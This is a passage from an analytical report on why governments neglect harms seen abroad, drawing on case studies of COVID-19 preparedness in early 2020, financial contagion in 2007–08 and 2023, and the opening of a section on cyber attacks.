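Two other explanations don't involve discounting. The government may not have been told about the foreign harm, or may have heard too late to act on it. If so, we would expect officials to act soon after they receive reliable information, and earlier records to contain no usable report. If those records do contain one and officials took no action for months, lack of information cannot be the whole explanation.

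Alternatively, officials may have had good reason to doubt that the danger applied at home. If so, their records should name a specific difference or gap in the evidence and show some attempt to check it. The officials should also have been just as cautious about a domestic report of the same quality. This explanation is easy to confuse with differencing, because officials point to differences in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out whether the difference was relevant to the cause of the harm and whether anyone looked into it at the time.

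Several explanations can apply to the same case. An official who expects no credit for acting has a motive to find differences between the foreign country and their own, and a warning that reaches the wrong office is unlikely to get much attention. The later cases are therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for finding a single cause.

| Explanation | What later cases should contain if it is right | What would count against it |
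|---|---|---|
| Officials judged the other place to be different | Unchecked lists of differences; action once a similar country suffers | Early action after a harm in a country officials regard as unlike their own |
| Voters do not reward preparation | Neglect of domestic warnings too; money for victims after the first harm at home; better preparation by unelected bodies | A rush to prevent a repeat after the first harm at home |
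| Attention is limited | Preparation that rises and falls with news coverage | Sustained preparation for a foreign harm that got little coverage |
| The warning reached an office without power or means | Accurate warnings that stopped at that office | Inaction by an office that had the warning, the power and the money |
| Governments learn mainly from their own failures | Faster preparation where the same kind of harm had struck before | Equally fast preparation by governments with no such experience |
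| The government was not told in time | No usable report in the records; action soon after one arrived | A good report followed by months of inaction |
| Officials had good reason to doubt | A specific, relevant doubt that someone tried to check | Quick acceptance of equally weak evidence from home |

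## What governments did while COVID-19 was still abroad

On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, announced that 27 people had pneumonia of unknown cause. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, according to *Chapter 1: understanding the pathogen*, part of a British government report on the pandemic. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China three days later. But in four announcements up to 19 January, the Wuhan commission gave no clear sign that people were infecting one another. A foreign government that did nothing in those three weeks could fairly say that nobody had told it the most important thing, whether the virus was spreading between people.

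That excuse ended on 20 January, when the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on Chinese state television that the disease passed from person to person. Zhong was famous for his work on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a closely related virus. On 23 January, after 444 confirmed cases, China locked down Wuhan and several nearby cities. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) puts the number of people affected at about 57 million. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, its highest alarm at the time under the International Health Regulations. By then there were almost 8,000 confirmed cases, all but 98 of them in China, and 170 deaths, all in China, according to *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2020).

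From 2 February the United States refused entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China, but it and the governments of western Europe did little to prepare at home. On 23 February Italy's confirmed cases jumped from 11 to 123. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when there were 118,000 confirmed cases in 114 countries, and the United States declared a national emergency two days later. Britain introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

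Italy, France, Britain and the United States had all found a few COVID-19 cases in travellers around the end of January, but they still had time to prepare because none yet had an outbreak like Wuhan's. Hou and colleagues estimated that Europe and the United States had four to eight weeks between the WHO's alarm and their own outbreaks. That was long enough to write plans, order equipment and start expanding laboratories, though perhaps not to finish.

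### The lost month

In its 2021 report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO's director-general convened to review the world's handling of COVID-19, called February 2020 a "lost month". Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, used the same words about Britain in *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. She was judging four governments, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services.

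The UK Covid Inquiry found that the warning signs were there once scientific advisers realised that China had many more serious cases than it was officially reporting and that the virus had already left the country. All four of the UK's governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the "reasonable worst case", the scenario officials plan around. It also became clear that Britain's testing and contact-tracing system was inadequate for a pandemic. Yet The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday in February 2020, and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the Cobra emergency committee that month.

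So in February, at least, the news had reached people in Britain with the power to act on it, and the country's failure was not one of reporting or routing. Routing may have mattered more elsewhere in western Europe. Tang, Caniza and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, observe that governments there at first concentrated on overseas aid, such as shipping protective equipment to China, rather than on reviewing their own preparedness, the habit that Zinn described.

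Much of the preparation Hallett found missing would have been cheap. None of the four governments had worked out how to impose or lift a lockdown, and none had looked hard enough at what closing schools would do to children. Officials could have done this work in February without closing any shops.

### What the figure of 23,000 deaths measures

The inquiry's best-known estimate is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had started a week earlier. Researchers at Imperial College London had modelled the earlier lockdown and estimated that it would have reduced deaths by 48%. The inquiry got its figure by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual ones.

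A week can matter this much because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every week, taking the same measures a week sooner roughly halves the size of the wave. This assumes that people would also have changed their behaviour a week sooner. If many people were already staying at home because of the news from Italy, an earlier order would have changed less.

The inquiry's summary did not disclose another assumption behind the figure. The model started both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, confirmed this with Neil Ferguson, who had given the evidence, and reported it in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The figure is therefore for a Britain that issued its advice on 9 March and locked down on 16 March, and it does not isolate the effect of the compulsory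 order. The watchdog also objected to the summary's claim that modelling had "established" the number.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that the word was too definitive. He wrote that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented those deaths, and that the academic paper behind the figure had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures. He added that Hallett based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence she heard, not just the model.

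Some critics reject the estimate. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a study in the journal *Health Economics* that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. But governments facing worse outbreaks are more likely to impose restrictions, so comparisons of this kind can make a useful measure look useless or even harmful. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) left lockdowns out of its analysis for this reason. The direction of the inquiry's estimate seems sound, but its size is uncertain.

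Whatever the right number is, it measures the harm from responding slowly in March, when the virus was already spreading in England. Hallett did not estimate the harm from failing to prepare in February. She thought that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter and conceivably unnecessary.

### Who paid attention to Wuhan

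In most countries, the public was no more alarmed than government ministers were. Hou and colleagues tracked internet searches in 12 countries from 1 December 2019 to 11 April 2020. They took searches for "coronavirus" as a sign of awareness, and searches for masks and hand sanitiser as a sign that people meant to protect themselves.

Outside China, searches for "coronavirus" began to fall on 31 January, the day after the WHO declared an emergency, and stayed low until late February. But in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, searches for masks and sanitiser rose soon after news that the disease spread between people, and they followed the number of new cases in China rather than at home. In Europe and the United States, these searches stayed low until Italy's outbreak, and in India, Brazil and South Africa until early March.

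Hou and colleagues concluded that most countries responded only after their own cases increased, but in their data, searches in Britain and the United States started to rise when cases jumped in Italy. People there had paid little attention to the epidemic in China and then noticed the one in Italy. That fits differencing but does not prove it, because Italy's outbreak was also new evidence that the virus could spread in a rich European country despite its defences.

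The search data can also understate early interest, because Google's index sets the busiest day at 100 and scales every other day to it. Even fairly high interest in January would look flat beside the peak in March. Public searches for masks are also weak evidence of whether governments decided to stockpile them.

### Places that had suffered before

To test whether East Asians reacted quickly just because they live near China, Ru and colleagues compared Google searches for "coronavirus" in 178 countries and territories between 20 and 31 January, when most had no cases. Searches averaged about 9 points on Google's scale. They were about 19 points higher in places where SARS had killed people in 2003, after adjusting for population, wealth, continent, trade with China and local cases. The difference remained when Asia was left out, but that result depends on very few countries, because only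 ten places in the whole sample had recorded SARS deaths.

Ru and colleagues then studied government responses, using data on school closures, travel controls and four other measures in 142 countries. As cases rose, governments responded much more sharply in countries that had experienced SARS deaths. The estimates imply that a tenfold increase in domestic cases multiplied the rate at which governments closed all schools by about 22 in these countries and by about 4 in the others. However, the analysis of each country began at its first domestic case, so it measures how fast governments responded to cases at home and does not show what they did while the virus was still abroad.

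*Learning from others' disasters* (Feitelson, Plaut and colleagues, 2022) addresses that question more directly. It compares Israel with South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, four places that had suffered from SARS or MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses. All five are small and densely populated, with open economies and few points of entry. The study examines each one's first response, laws, emergency institutions, public communication and economic measures.

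The four East Asian governments had changed their arrangements for health emergencies after their own outbreaks. Singapore amended its Infectious Diseases Act in 2003 and about twenty times afterwards. South Korea adopted new legal powers for quarantine and surveillance after MERS. Taiwan gave neighbourhood representatives a role in health emergencies, and in 2020 local organisations checked daily on people in home quarantine. Feitelson and colleagues found that Israel had neither borrowed from any of these governments nor adapted what it had learned from several periods of rocket attacks.

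After six months Israel had 41.2 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with 5.61 in South Korea and 0.29 in Taiwan, even though its first case came a month later than theirs and it used the harshest restrictions of the five countries. But Singapore, which had experience with SARS, still had 7,893 infections per million, well above Israel's 4,356. Israel alone is also weak evidence about the other countries that escaped SARS.

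South Korea prepared for epidemics after a mostly foreign outbreak as well as after one of its own. It had only three confirmed SARS cases, so SARS was almost entirely a foreign harm, yet the government worked on hospitals and epidemic preparedness afterwards. It evidently didn't do enough of the right kind of preparation. MERS then hit the country harder than almost any other, and critics accused the government of secrecy and of having no strategy. The reforms that helped in 2020 came after that failure.

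Governments with experience may have taken the news from Wuhan more seriously, but they also had laws, laboratories and trained staff left over from the last outbreak. In the cost rule, these lower the cost of preparing (C) and raise the share of the loss that preparing avoids (r), so a government that has them should act at a lower chance of harm, even if its estimate of the danger is the same as other governments'. The search data suggest that these resources are only part of the explanation, because members of the public, who don't have them, also paid more attention in countries with SARS deaths.

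Chang and colleagues also found fewer cases and deaths in 2020 in countries with more experience of SARS. SARS experience ranked third among the 21 national characteristics they used to explain differences in case numbers across 91 countries. Self-reported life satisfaction ranked fourth, with more satisfied countries doing worse, which is a good reason not to treat these correlations as causal.

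### What governments kept from Ebola

The response to the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa seems to be a counterexample. *Systems analysis of the effects of the 2014-16 Ebola crisis* (Hanson-DeFusco, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 803 documents for policy changes that governments had made because of the epidemic. It counted 11 countries as affected, ten of which reused their Ebola policies against COVID-19. It also found documented changes in 164 of the 234 countries and territories that had no Ebola cases. If 70% of unaffected governments prepared because of an epidemic elsewhere, the claim that governments discount foreign harms is doubtful.

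But the standard for a change was low. Most of the unaffected countries had made fairly modest changes, such as training staff, consulting the WHO and revising some protocols. The reviewers searched for each country's name together with words such as "Ebola", "policy reform" and "changes", which is a better way to find activity than to show how much it mattered. Countries that had made changes did not have significantly fewer COVID-19 cases or deaths per million in 2020. A single Ebola case was enough to count a country as affected, so the affected group included Britain, Italy, Spain and the United States.

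The review is still evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that governments do nothing to prepare for harms they see abroad. Many governments acted in response to a distant epidemic, and the WHO had urged all of them to. But countries that had revised a protocol were evidently still far from able to handle COVID-19.

### Reacting to a harm and copying a policy

When rich countries did act, they acted at nearly the same time. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that about 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although their hospitals, populations and outbreaks differed widely. The measures studied included closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement.

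Sebhatu and colleagues modelled how quickly 36 countries adopted such measures nationwide after their first case, between 15 January and 30 March. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised the rate at which a government adopted the measure by about 32% (95% confidence interval: 13% to 54%). The number of deaths in a country was a poor predictor of how quickly it adopted them. They concluded that governments were largely following one another.

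Evidence that governments copied each other's policies is consistent with evidence that they ignored harms abroad, because copying a policy is different from reacting to a harm. A government reacts to a foreign harm when it treats the harm as evidence about its own risk and chooses measures to match that risk. It copies a foreign policy when it treats another government's decision as a reason to do the same, which it can do without estimating its own risk. China's epidemic and lockdown were both public knowledge from 23 January, but most Western governments neither reacted to the epidemic nor copied the lockdown until the virus was spreading in Europe.

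Copying can be sensible, since a neighbour may know something useful. Sebhatu and colleagues also suggest that ministers copy to protect themselves, since a minister who acts when everyone else does can't be accused of being slow. The newspaper experiment by Kim and colleagues hints at a third reason, which is that another country's policy gives people something to ask for, while its case numbers alone do not.

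Neighbouring countries could also have acted at the same time because they were reacting to the same news. Sebhatu and colleagues measured time from each country's first case, so anything that frightened all of Europe in the same week might look like imitation. Their main result held when they controlled for the WHO's pandemic declaration on 11 March. The effect was also weaker when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of the region, which suggests copying. But Austrian or French ministers may have been responding more to deaths in Italy than to Italian policy, and the model cannot fully separate the two. The evidence for copying is perhaps clearest for schools. *The global viralization of policies* found that more globalised countries closed schools sooner, although school closures were not a top priority in the WHO's recommendations.

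If every government waits for a neighbour to act, the whole region waits until one country is in serious trouble. The others then time their response to that country's outbreak rather than their own, so some act late and others early. For the early ones, copying can produce real preparation. Many central and eastern European countries imposed restrictions while they had few cases, and Tang and colleagues report that daily cases there stayed well under 1,000 through the first wave. They think these countries also benefited from having fewer of the popular ski resorts through which the virus spread, so the restrictions were not the only cause. Still, a government can evidently prepare in time without judging the foreign harm correctly, provided a neighbour acts first.

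### Uncertain science and trusted plans

Governments that waited can say in their defence, with some justification, that nobody knew how dangerous the virus was. Officials who remembered that swine flu had proved mild in 2009, or that other countries had contained SARS and MERS, had some reason not to assume the worst about the outbreak in Wuhan. Hallett accepts that ministers at first lacked data and a full understanding of how the disease was spreading.

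Uncertainty is a much better reason to delay a lockdown than to delay planning for one. Closing schools and businesses does great damage if the danger turns out to be small, so waiting for better evidence may be worth the risk. Testing and planning cost far less. If expanding laboratories in February would have cost £100 million and avoided £10 billion of losses in a serious epidemic, for example, it would have been worth doing at any chance of such an epidemic above 1%. Waiting was also harmful in itself, because laboratories take weeks to expand and infections multiply in the meantime.

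Ministers can also say they believed the country was ready. Hallett found that all four governments relied partly on "misleading assurances" that it was. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* traces these assurances to the Department of Health and Social Care, and reports that the belief was widely held. The Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their readiness for epidemics, had encouraged this belief. Tang and colleagues point out that it put the United States first and Britain second. It ranked Vietnam, which did far better in the first wave, fiftieth.

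Britain had plans for a pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, objected to the phrase "absence of a plan" when he gave evidence, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023). But the plans assumed that the country would deal with the consequences of a pandemic rather than try to suppress it, and by then China was showing that suppression was at least possible. Britain had even written a plan for a coronavirus pandemic in 2005, after the mostly foreign SARS epidemic, but Tang and colleagues report that it later went "missing".

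When a government trusts its plan too much, that is complacency rather than discounting, because it would be just as confident about an outbreak in Manchester. It becomes differencing when officials treat the plan as the reason Wuhan's experience does not apply to them, without checking whether the plan would work against this virus. British ministers seem to have come close to that. Other governments may have done the same, since Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries with more hospital beds adopted restrictions more slowly, and *The global viralization of policies* found that countries with better-prepared health systems closed schools later. But countries with more beds also had less to fear from a surge of patients, so some may have been right to wait.

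### When the harm was at home

Hallett found that the British governments were late again when the second wave came in the autumn of 2020, and called this "inexcusable". By then Britain had suffered tens of thousands of deaths, scientists understood the virus much better, and the governments had known since early in the pandemic that another wave was likely. Their delay is rough evidence that the harm being in China was not the main reason ministers were slow in February. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the one that began in England on 5 November, or conceivably prevented it. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks and did not need a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

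Distance from Wuhan therefore cannot be the whole reason for the delay in March. Restrictions burden voters immediately and earn politicians little credit, which gives politicians a reason to wait wherever the warning comes from. Two international comparisons fit this explanation, though neither proves it. Sebhatu and colleagues found that more democratic countries adopted restrictions slightly more slowly, a result that only just reached statistical significance. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, which covers more than 100 countries, found that more globalised countries tended to have more cases at home before they first restricted travel. These countries presumably had the most to lose by closing their borders. Voters can reward a government for handling an epidemic well, as they did in South Korea, where the ruling alliance won that year's general election by a landslide,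 but a government has to act before it can be sure of that reward.

The first wave did change the less costly kinds of preparation. Britain's testing, surveillance and data were all much better by the autumn, according to Hallett. Some of that improvement would have come later than March even if the work had begun in January. The case that governments discounted harm abroad is strongest for lockdown planning, which needed no new laboratories. The four governments wrote no plan for imposing and lifting a lockdown while only China was locked down. Hallett found that they planned the end of a lockdown more effectively only in 2021, after the failures of their own first year.

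## How financial crises abroad were read as other countries' problems

Bank supervisors, unlike most health ministries, spend much of their time on problems that start in other countries. Many never face voters, and by 2007 they had watched crises spread from Mexico, Thailand and Russia. If governments neglect foreign harms mainly because nobody monitors them, or because elections don't reward preparation, they should have prepared best for financial crises.

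### How a loss crosses a border

A financial crisis abroad spreads most simply through the assets that banks own. Suppose a German bank has €50 million of capital and holds €100 million of securities that pay out when American homeowners repay their mortgages. If defaults cut the value of the securities to €60 million, the bank loses €40 million of its capital. Another €10 million of losses would wipe out the rest, so the bank will probably lend less to German companies.

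IKB, a bank that lent mainly to medium-sized German firms, had set up investment vehicles that used short-term loans to buy American mortgage securities. These investments got the bank into trouble, and its state-owned main shareholder had to rescue it at the end of July 2007. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists IKB among the first European banks to seek state aid.

American mortgages can also damage a bank that owns none. Many banks make 25-year loans with money they have borrowed for a few months, so they need lenders to keep renewing. When lenders know that some banks have made large losses but can't tell which, it is safest for each lender to lend to none of them. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value the American mortgage securities in them. Banks across Europe then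 became reluctant to lend to one another.

Northern Rock, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, had hardly any American mortgages but borrowed most of its money in the financial markets. The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock* traces the lender's problems to when lending between banks fell sharply. On 14 September the Bank of England announced an emergency loan, and thousands of savers rushed to take their money out. The government nationalised Northern Rock the following February.

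In the third route, investors see a crisis in one country, look for others with similar weaknesses, and withdraw their money from those too. This can happen even when the countries have no financial links to each other. The first two routes transmit a crisis from one country to another, but in the third, the crisis abroad draws attention to a weakness the countries share.

### Five weeks in Britain

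Britain had about five weeks between the BNP Paribas announcement and the run on Northern Rock, and a parliamentary committee thought the authorities had used that time badly. According to *Northern Rock*, a news summary of the committee's findings, the Bank of England should have been "more proactive" in August and ministers took too long to guarantee deposits. The committee also said that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised Northern Rock, had never tackled the fundamental problems of the bank's business model.

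The criticism of the FSA is about complacency, since the bank's business model was risky before American borrowers began to default. Five weeks was too short to rebuild a large bank's funding, but the government could have drafted a guarantee in that time. British deposit insurance then covered savings in full only up to £2,000, so anyone with more had a good reason to join the queue, and the run ended soon after the government promised to protect savers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) recommended giving a single authority the new powers to deal with failing banks and responsibility for the deposit protection fund.

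### "Above all an American problem"

Germany had months of evidence that the crisis was hurting its own banks. BayernLB, its second-largest state bank, revealed in March 2008 that the crisis had cost it €4.3 billion, and the government needed a further €9 billion package for another bank, IKB, before it could sell IKB that August. Yet on 25 September, ten days after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, told parliament that the crisis was "above all an American problem" (the Telegraph's translation, reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *German Minister*, 2008). He also called German banking "relatively robust", according to Vickrey's *Steinbrück*.

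Within days, Hypo Real Estate, a German property lender that had said it expected no harm from American mortgages, was close to collapse. The government put together a €35 billion rescue in early October. On 7 October, Chancellor Merkel told parliament that the situation was serious and without precedent (Merkel 2008, *Regierungserklärung von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel zur Lage auf den Finanzmärkten*). Eight days later, Finance Minister Steinbrück thanked the parties for helping to get a bank stabilisation law under way more or less in a sprint (Steinbrück 2008, *Regierungserklärung des Bundesministers der Finanzen, Peer Steinbrück, zum Finanzmarktstabilisierungsgesetz*).

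Steinbrück's September speech is not a clean example of discounting a harm abroad, because German banks had already been taking losses for more than a year. TradeArabia's *US no more financial superpower says Germany* (2008) reports that he also expected the turmoil to leave "deep marks" on both sides of the Atlantic. Much of the speech was about who had caused the crisis, and he had a case for blaming the United States, but a crisis with an American cause can still be a German problem. Calling it American may have made it easier to treat IKB and BayernLB as isolated accidents, which is differencing applied to events at home.

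The rush to draft a bank stabilisation law is better evidence of poor preparation than the speech, because officials could have drafted one with little effort at any time after IKB's rescue.

### Why the IMF gave no clear warning

Governments had reason to expect a warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and is supposed to tell them about dangers, including those that may reach them from abroad. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the IMF gave few clear warnings between 2004 and the start of the crisis. The IMF's main message was still optimistic in April 2007. It became more cautious that October, but by the summer of 2008 its senior officials were saying in public that the worst was over.

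The IMF's staff had most of what they needed to do better. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown crisis. Nobody followed up on his warning. The IMF's own reports on financial stability described many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and beneath reassuring headlines. Almost half of the IMF economists who worked on individual countries said they seldom or never used those reports, most often because the analysis gave them no insight into the country they covered.

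The evaluators' most telling evidence is about which countries IMF staff thought could have a crisis. In 2001 the IMF launched a regular exercise to identify vulnerable economies, and it covered only emerging markets. It worked quite well for those countries. Using data from September 2007, it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or high vulnerability. In 2003–04 some senior staff and board members suggested including rich countries, but the IMF left them out until 2009. Some senior staff later said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. When staff applied a version for rich countries to data from 2006, it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. Staff had built that version with hindsight, which makes the result look better, but several rich countries had also had serious banking crises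 in the recent past.

This is differencing by category, because the staff believed that crises were unlikely in countries with sophisticated markets and did not see how much America and Britain resembled countries that had already had crises. One unit covered both Britain and Ireland, yet it raised concerns about Ireland that it did not discuss with Britain. The staff even encouraged Germany and Canada to make their banks more innovative and profitable, like American and British banks. Some of the "impediments" the staff wanted removed helped protect the two countries in the crisis.

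The evaluators concluded that lack of data was "not a core reason" for the failure. Staff had ignored or misread figures on credit growth and household debt, and had raised the alarm in emerging markets with less data. IMF staff disputed this in a formal reply (IMF, 2011), saying they could not see which institutions held which risks and so could not tell whether banks had spread the danger or concentrated it. Both sides are probably partly right. Better data would have helped to locate the losses, but staff did not need it to ask what a fall in house prices would do to banks. The reply also fairly objected that "groupthink", the evaluators' main diagnosis, was "as much a description as an explanation".

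There was little harm abroad to learn from before the summer of 2007, so most of the evaluation concerns a failure to foresee a crisis rather than to react to one. The events of 2008 are more relevant here. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries criticised the figure as alarmist.

### Investors who looked again

The economist Morris Goldstein coined the term "wake-up call" in 1998 to describe the effect of Thailand's 1997 currency crisis on investors. They had regarded East Asia as a miracle, but the crisis prompted them to examine Thailand's neighbours, where they found similar weaknesses that had been there all along.

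*The Origin of the Asian Financial Turmoil* (1998), which Goldstein wrote with John Hawkins for Australia's central bank, compared the wake-up call explanation with the alternative that harm spread through direct links between countries. Malaysia sent 4.6% of its exports to Thailand, Indonesia 2.2% and South Korea 1.8%. On this and similar measures, Indonesia and South Korea should have suffered less than Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan or Hong Kong, but they did not. Goldstein and Hawkins then ranked seven Asian economies on fourteen signs of economic weakness. By this ranking, Thailand was the most vulnerable, followed by Indonesia, which suffered most. This fits the wake-up call explanation well, although the ranking covered only seven countries and was made after the crisis had hit.

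Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion*, ran a much larger test on the crisis of 2007–09. They divided the stock markets of 55 countries by industry into 415 portfolios and used weekly returns from January 1995 to March 2009, dating the crisis from 7 August 2007. They estimated how closely each portfolio normally followed the American market, the world's financial companies and its own country's market. Some fall was therefore expected when American shares fell, and they counted as contagion only movement beyond what these normal links predicted.

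| Average exposure of a portfolio to | In normal times | Increase during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The American market | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Global financial companies | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Its own country's market | 0.49 | 0.25 |

An exposure of 0.40 means that a portfolio tends to fall by 4% when the American market falls by 10%. Exposure to the domestic market rose the most, by about half. Contagion was worse in countries with high political risk, high unemployment and large trade or government budget deficits. Trade and banking links to other countries did not explain the contagion. Bekaert and colleagues took this as confirmation of the wake-up call hypothesis. They call the American effect economically small, though an increase of a third is not negligible.

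The normal links still explained a good part of the falls, so the result does not contradict what happened at IKB. Investors also need not have discovered anything new about a country to sell. A government with a large deficit has less money to rescue its banks, so they may have sold because the same shock would do more damage there. A crisis does not always prompt investors to reassess other countries, either. Bekaert and colleagues found no such domestic effect when the technology bubble burst in 2000–02.

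Even so, the test supports the first step of the argument, that a harm abroad is evidence about risk at home. Most of the relevant evidence was public, so after a crisis began elsewhere, a country's finance ministry could look up its deficits just as investors could.

Investors may reassess a country before its own government does because it costs them little to act. Suppose selling a holding and buying it back later costs 1% of its value, and a crisis would halve that value. Selling makes sense if the chance of a crisis is above 2%, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost of trading. A government that orders banks to raise capital imposes costs on borrowers and shareholders, and its supervisors may have to explain why they thought the banks had enough capital the year before. Investors also routinely compare countries because they can choose between them, while a national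 supervisor oversees only one.

This does not mean that investors are better forecasters. Goldstein and Hawkins note that markets seemed to be "asleep at the wheel" before July 1997, and that two leading rating agencies had not downgraded Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand in the previous year and a half. Investors can also cause the crisis they fear by selling, so a country's collapse after they left does not prove that they had judged it correctly.

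### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, said it was checking the "direct and indirect exposure" of Swiss institutions to spot contagion early (FX Empire, *Swiss regulator monitoring banks and insurers after SVB collapse*). On 15 March, FINMA and the central bank said in a joint statement that the American failures posed no "direct risk of contagion" for Swiss financial markets (FINMA, 2023). They added that Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, met its capital and liquidity requirements, and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary.

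That same day customers began to withdraw large deposits from Credit Suisse, and other institutions cut how much they would risk with it. On Sunday 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse. The following week the Swiss National Bank said that the American turmoil had rapidly intensified a crisis of confidence, with "a direct impact" on Credit Suisse's liquidity.

Both statements can be true. Swiss banks may well have had little money in Silicon Valley Bank, in which case its failure would not have spread to them through direct losses. But depositors had just seen how fast a bank could fail, and they looked for another weak one. Credit Suisse was an obvious candidate, since its customers had already withdrawn very large sums the previous autumn.

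Swiss officials could learn little about Credit Suisse's soundness from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and they had years of better evidence at home. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse had caused its collapse. The American failure was more informative about timing. Five days were enough to prepare emergency loans from the central bank, which allowed time for the takeover, but not enough to repair Credit Suisse.

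Reassurance can also be correct. On 19 March, Lagarde (2023) described euro area banks as "resilient" in *Statement by Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank*, and no large bank there went on to collapse as Credit Suisse had.

### When a warning could start a run

Officials had a good reason to avoid saying anything alarming in these cases. A bank cannot repay all its depositors at once, because it has lent out most of their money. If depositors expect a run, each of them does better to withdraw early, even from a bank that would otherwise survive. A finance minister who tells parliament that the country's banks are fragile may therefore start a run. Northern Rock's savers rushed to withdraw their money as the Bank of England's loan was announced, according to an archived news story on News Sniffer, although the loan was meant to keep the bank open. Mayes, in *Lessons from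 the Northern Rock Episode*, stresses the importance of depositors keeping access to their money. They can fear losing access even if they expect to get their money back eventually.

IMF staff similarly said that they must be ready to speak frankly, at least in private, when a public warning might upset markets. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what officials believed. Steinbrück might have called German banks robust because he feared they were not. The Swiss statement of 15 March combined reassurance with an offer of central bank money, which suggests that its drafters took the danger seriously.

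But the defence applies only to what officials say in public, so it does not explain why the FSA failed to test Northern Rock properly against a loss of funding, or why Germany had no bank law ready. It also fails for most of the IMF's record. The IMF's board discussed risks to the world economy in strictly confidential sessions, where nobody had to worry about frightening depositors. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the views expressed there largely matched the public ones, and in July 2008 the board was told that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased. Many staff were more worried than that, but they had a different reason to keep some of their doubts quiet. Several senior staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career".

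### Which explanations fit

The electoral explanation predicts that bodies that don't answer to voters will prepare better than ministers, but the IMF, the FSA and the Bank of England all prepared poorly. Their staff may have faced a similar incentive at work, since IMF economists noticed that nobody was penalized for sharing a view that turned out to be wrong. Lack of attention doesn't explain the poor preparation either, because the American housing bubble was on magazine covers by the middle of 2006.

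Differencing, or dismissing the lessons of a crisis because it happened in a different kind of country, fits the IMF's record best. It is also the only explanation backed by something close to a controlled comparison, because the IMF applied a test to emerging economies but not to rich ones. Communication failures mattered too, since warnings in the IMF's financial stability reports did not reach its discussions with the countries concerned. For individual banks, missing information was a real obstacle, at least until the losses became public.

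Experience may have helped, as it did with SARS. Before 2007, several emerging economies in the regions hit hardest by earlier crises were running trade surpluses and had built up large foreign reserves. Their officials felt that the IMF was pressing them to slow this build-up, but the evaluators thought the reserves helped them through the worst. Many commentators were surprised at how well Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico held up. But Bekaert and colleagues found that share prices in all of these countries except Mexico fell further than expected from the country's normal links to other markets.

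## How cyber attacks abroad were treated before they struck at home

A finance ministry has to compare two whole economies to judge whether a foreign banking crisis matters at home. The comparison is much simpler after an attack on a widely used program. A hospital in England only has to check whether it runs the same program as a company attacked in Madrid and, if so, whether it has installed the manufacturer's patch. In Bayes' rule, k is very high for a hospital running the unpatched program and close to 1 for one that has installed the patch.

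But such an attack can reach another country within hours, so an organisation has to do most of its preparation before the first victim abroad reports anything.

### WannaCry and the English health service

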